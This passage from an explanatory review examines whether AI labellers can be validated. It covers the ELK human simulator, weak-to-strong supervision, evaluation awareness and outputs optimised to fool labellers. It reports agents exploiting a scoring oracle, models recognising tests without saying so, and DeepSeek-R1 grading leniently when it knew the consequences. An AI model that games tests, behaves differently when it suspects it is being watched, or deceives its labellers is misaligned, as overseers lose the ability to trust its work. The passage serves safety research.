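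The bottom two cases separate the labellers only if someone knows the truth from another source. If the reference standard is human labels, these cases favour the labeller that predicts human judgements. Christiano and colleagues point out that training has the same bias, because it favours whichever reporter copies the mistakes in the human labels.

Useful test items are those that people get wrong but whose answers are known independently. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which five annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. A labeller that reported the truth would score 100%, while one that predicted the annotators' labels would score 60%. Machine-checked proofs and cases with withheld information can provide more examples.

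A good score on these items rules out only some kinds of imitation. A labeller that predicts what a specialist would conclude passes every test that specialists can mark. A proof that specialists accepted but a proof checker later rejected would expose this labeller, but only for proofs. Ruling out imitation on tasks that no one can judge would require a task of that kind with a known answer.

Researchers have also looked for ways to favour the truthful reporter without new test items. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. But this would also reward a reporter that picks at random among the situations that fit the video, since its answers vary a lot without being more truthful.

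Christiano and colleagues were looking for a training method that works even in the worst case, so their argument shows only that the human simulator is possible. How likely it is depends on what models learn from imperfect labels.

### What models learn from weak labels

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by letting a small model play the part of the fallible human. They trained a much stronger model on the small model's labels, mistakes included, and checked the result against true labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

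gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would also be 60% accurate, so it would recover none of the gap.

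Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so the labels only have to bring it out. But on the preference data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, the task closest to AI labelling, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

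The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which independent errors could not explain. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. However, Burns and colleagues warn that their strong models may not have learned much about how small models err, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. Imitation may therefore be a bigger problem with human labels than these experiments suggest.

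Collecting more labels from the same people could make the student model worse. A student that perfectly fits unlimited weak labels also reproduces every mistake in them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives conditions under which the student beats its teacher only when the number of labels is neither too small nor too large. Filtering the labels may work better. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor of which weak labels are correct, keeps the most trustworthy ones, and reports almost no loss in performance compared with using true labels.

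The highest figure comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better training methods. On chat preferences, the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between two small models, compared with 23% for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned over seven days. The agents' best method also worked on maths and code, but another failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, the improvement was within the noise.

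The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on true labels. They used this to exploit the test, for instance by trying many random seeds. On a task that no one can judge, there would be no such score for guiding the search or detecting failed methods.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for features that could distract a model from the truth. They tested methods that use labels from an easier task or no labels at all. Adding a note to maths problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions reduced most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual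 accuracy.

One of the better results came from a method trained only on comparisons between numbers. In a large model, it scored the safe sequence of computer commands above the malicious one in 87% of pairs, but in a smaller model it did so in only 67%. None of the methods was reliable across the tests, and all were nearly as confident about political opinions, which had no right answer, as about maths. A developer therefore can't rely on the labeller's confidence to show when it is no longer accurate.

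### Labellers that can recognise a test

A validation score is misleading if the labeller takes more care, or applies a different standard, when it recognises a test. Suppose the labeller is right on 95% of the items it treats as tests and 85% of the rest. If it treats 60% of the validation items and 10% of the real ones as tests, it scores 91% in validation and 86% in use. The difference approaches 10 points as the labeller gets better at telling validation items from real ones.

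Current models are quite good at telling evaluations from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% to 89%. In each of the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, the newest model did best.

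A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3%, down from 11.0%. Searching the labeller's reasoning for the word "test" would therefore miss most cases. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one leading model voiced such suspicions so often that an outside evaluator declined to assess its alignment.

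These results show that models can recognise tests, but not that AI labellers mark differently when they do. The closest evidence comes from *Context Over Content*, in which Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three labellers what would happen to the model they were judging. DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without this information, but only 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to the judged model's release to millions of users. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

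The labellers were usually more lenient whichever consequence the prompt mentioned, even when leniency could expose the public to a harmful model. None of the prompts added an irrelevant sentence for comparison, so some of the effect may come from changing the prompt at all. Even so, if one sentence can move the result by 10 points, a labeller should have exactly the same prompt in validation as in use.

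The obvious precaution is to mix items with known answers into the labeller's ordinary tasks. This works well if the two look alike. But if an ordinary task is a million lines of code and an item with a known answer is a few hundred lines, the labeller can tell them apart by length alone.

### Outputs selected to please the labeller

Even if a labeller passes all these tests, training a model against it changes the outputs the labeller has to judge. Selecting outputs by the labeller's score can do the same without any training. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an error that the labeller misses, and it scores these answers above every correct one. On ordinary answers, this fault lowers the labeller's accuracy by one percentage point. But if the developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one contains the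 error, in which case the answer kept will be wrong. Egashira and colleagues found a similar effect when they used reinforcement learning with faulty checkers.

In the vault example, the system searches for actions whose results the labeller rates as good. If the labeller predicts what a person would conclude, a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake scores as well as one that protects it. A weak system might never find a plan like the first, so the labeller could be accurate for years and fail only once the system became capable enough to find one.

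Ordinary training provides some evidence of this. Canavan and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people but no more accurate. *VeriGate* (2026) found that wrong answers a reward model scored highly were generally longer than wrong answers it scored low. If longer answers were rare in the validation set, the labeller's accuracy there would be a poor guide to its accuracy after training.

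Developers can keep testing the labeller on the trained model's latest outputs only if someone can check those outputs. Otherwise they have to test it on easier tasks, where the model may not need to fool the labeller because it can do the work well.

### Easier checks and smaller steps

The best reason for optimism is that checking work is often much easier than producing it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses the example of a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding one in a large network can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. The paper shows that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. A labeller might therefore stay accurate on the work of a much stronger model.

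A hard judgement may also split into small steps. People can judge single steps of a 500-step argument even though they can't judge the whole argument at a glance, so they can validate a labeller on single steps. If the long argument contains only steps of the same kind, the labeller never has to judge anything harder than what people have checked, which would remove most of the need to extrapolate.

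*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person who checks a model's claims can safely extend a validation to tasks no one can judge. This requires a limit on how often a false claim can survive a check, however cleverly the model argues. Some tasks have such a limit, such as checking the product of two large matrices. The checker can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compare the results, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so it survives five independent checks at most about 3% of the time.

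Each extra check also gives the checker another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time will accept a true claim about 90% of the time after five checks, but only 36% after fifty.

Most judgements don't come with a check as powerful as the one for matrices. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule with many requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one of 200 requirements, checking one at random has only a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem, and 200 random checks would still miss it 37% of the time. Checking every requirement once would be better, but that is possible only because someone has a complete list.

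The practical results are mixed too. Zhang and colleagues had one model question another about its answers to very hard exam questions. The answers that went unrevised were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

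Checking an answer is also not always easier than producing one. A proposed route either works or has a visible fault, but the claim that a million lines of code are safe covers everything the code might do. A labeller can confirm a bug once someone points it out and still have no practical way to confirm that there are no others.

Splitting a task that no one can judge into steps doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide whether the steps cover everything that matters. For example, a labeller might check a safety argument that covers ten kinds of attack and correctly confirm that each would fail. The system would still be unsafe if an eleventh kind, which nobody had thought of, could succeed.
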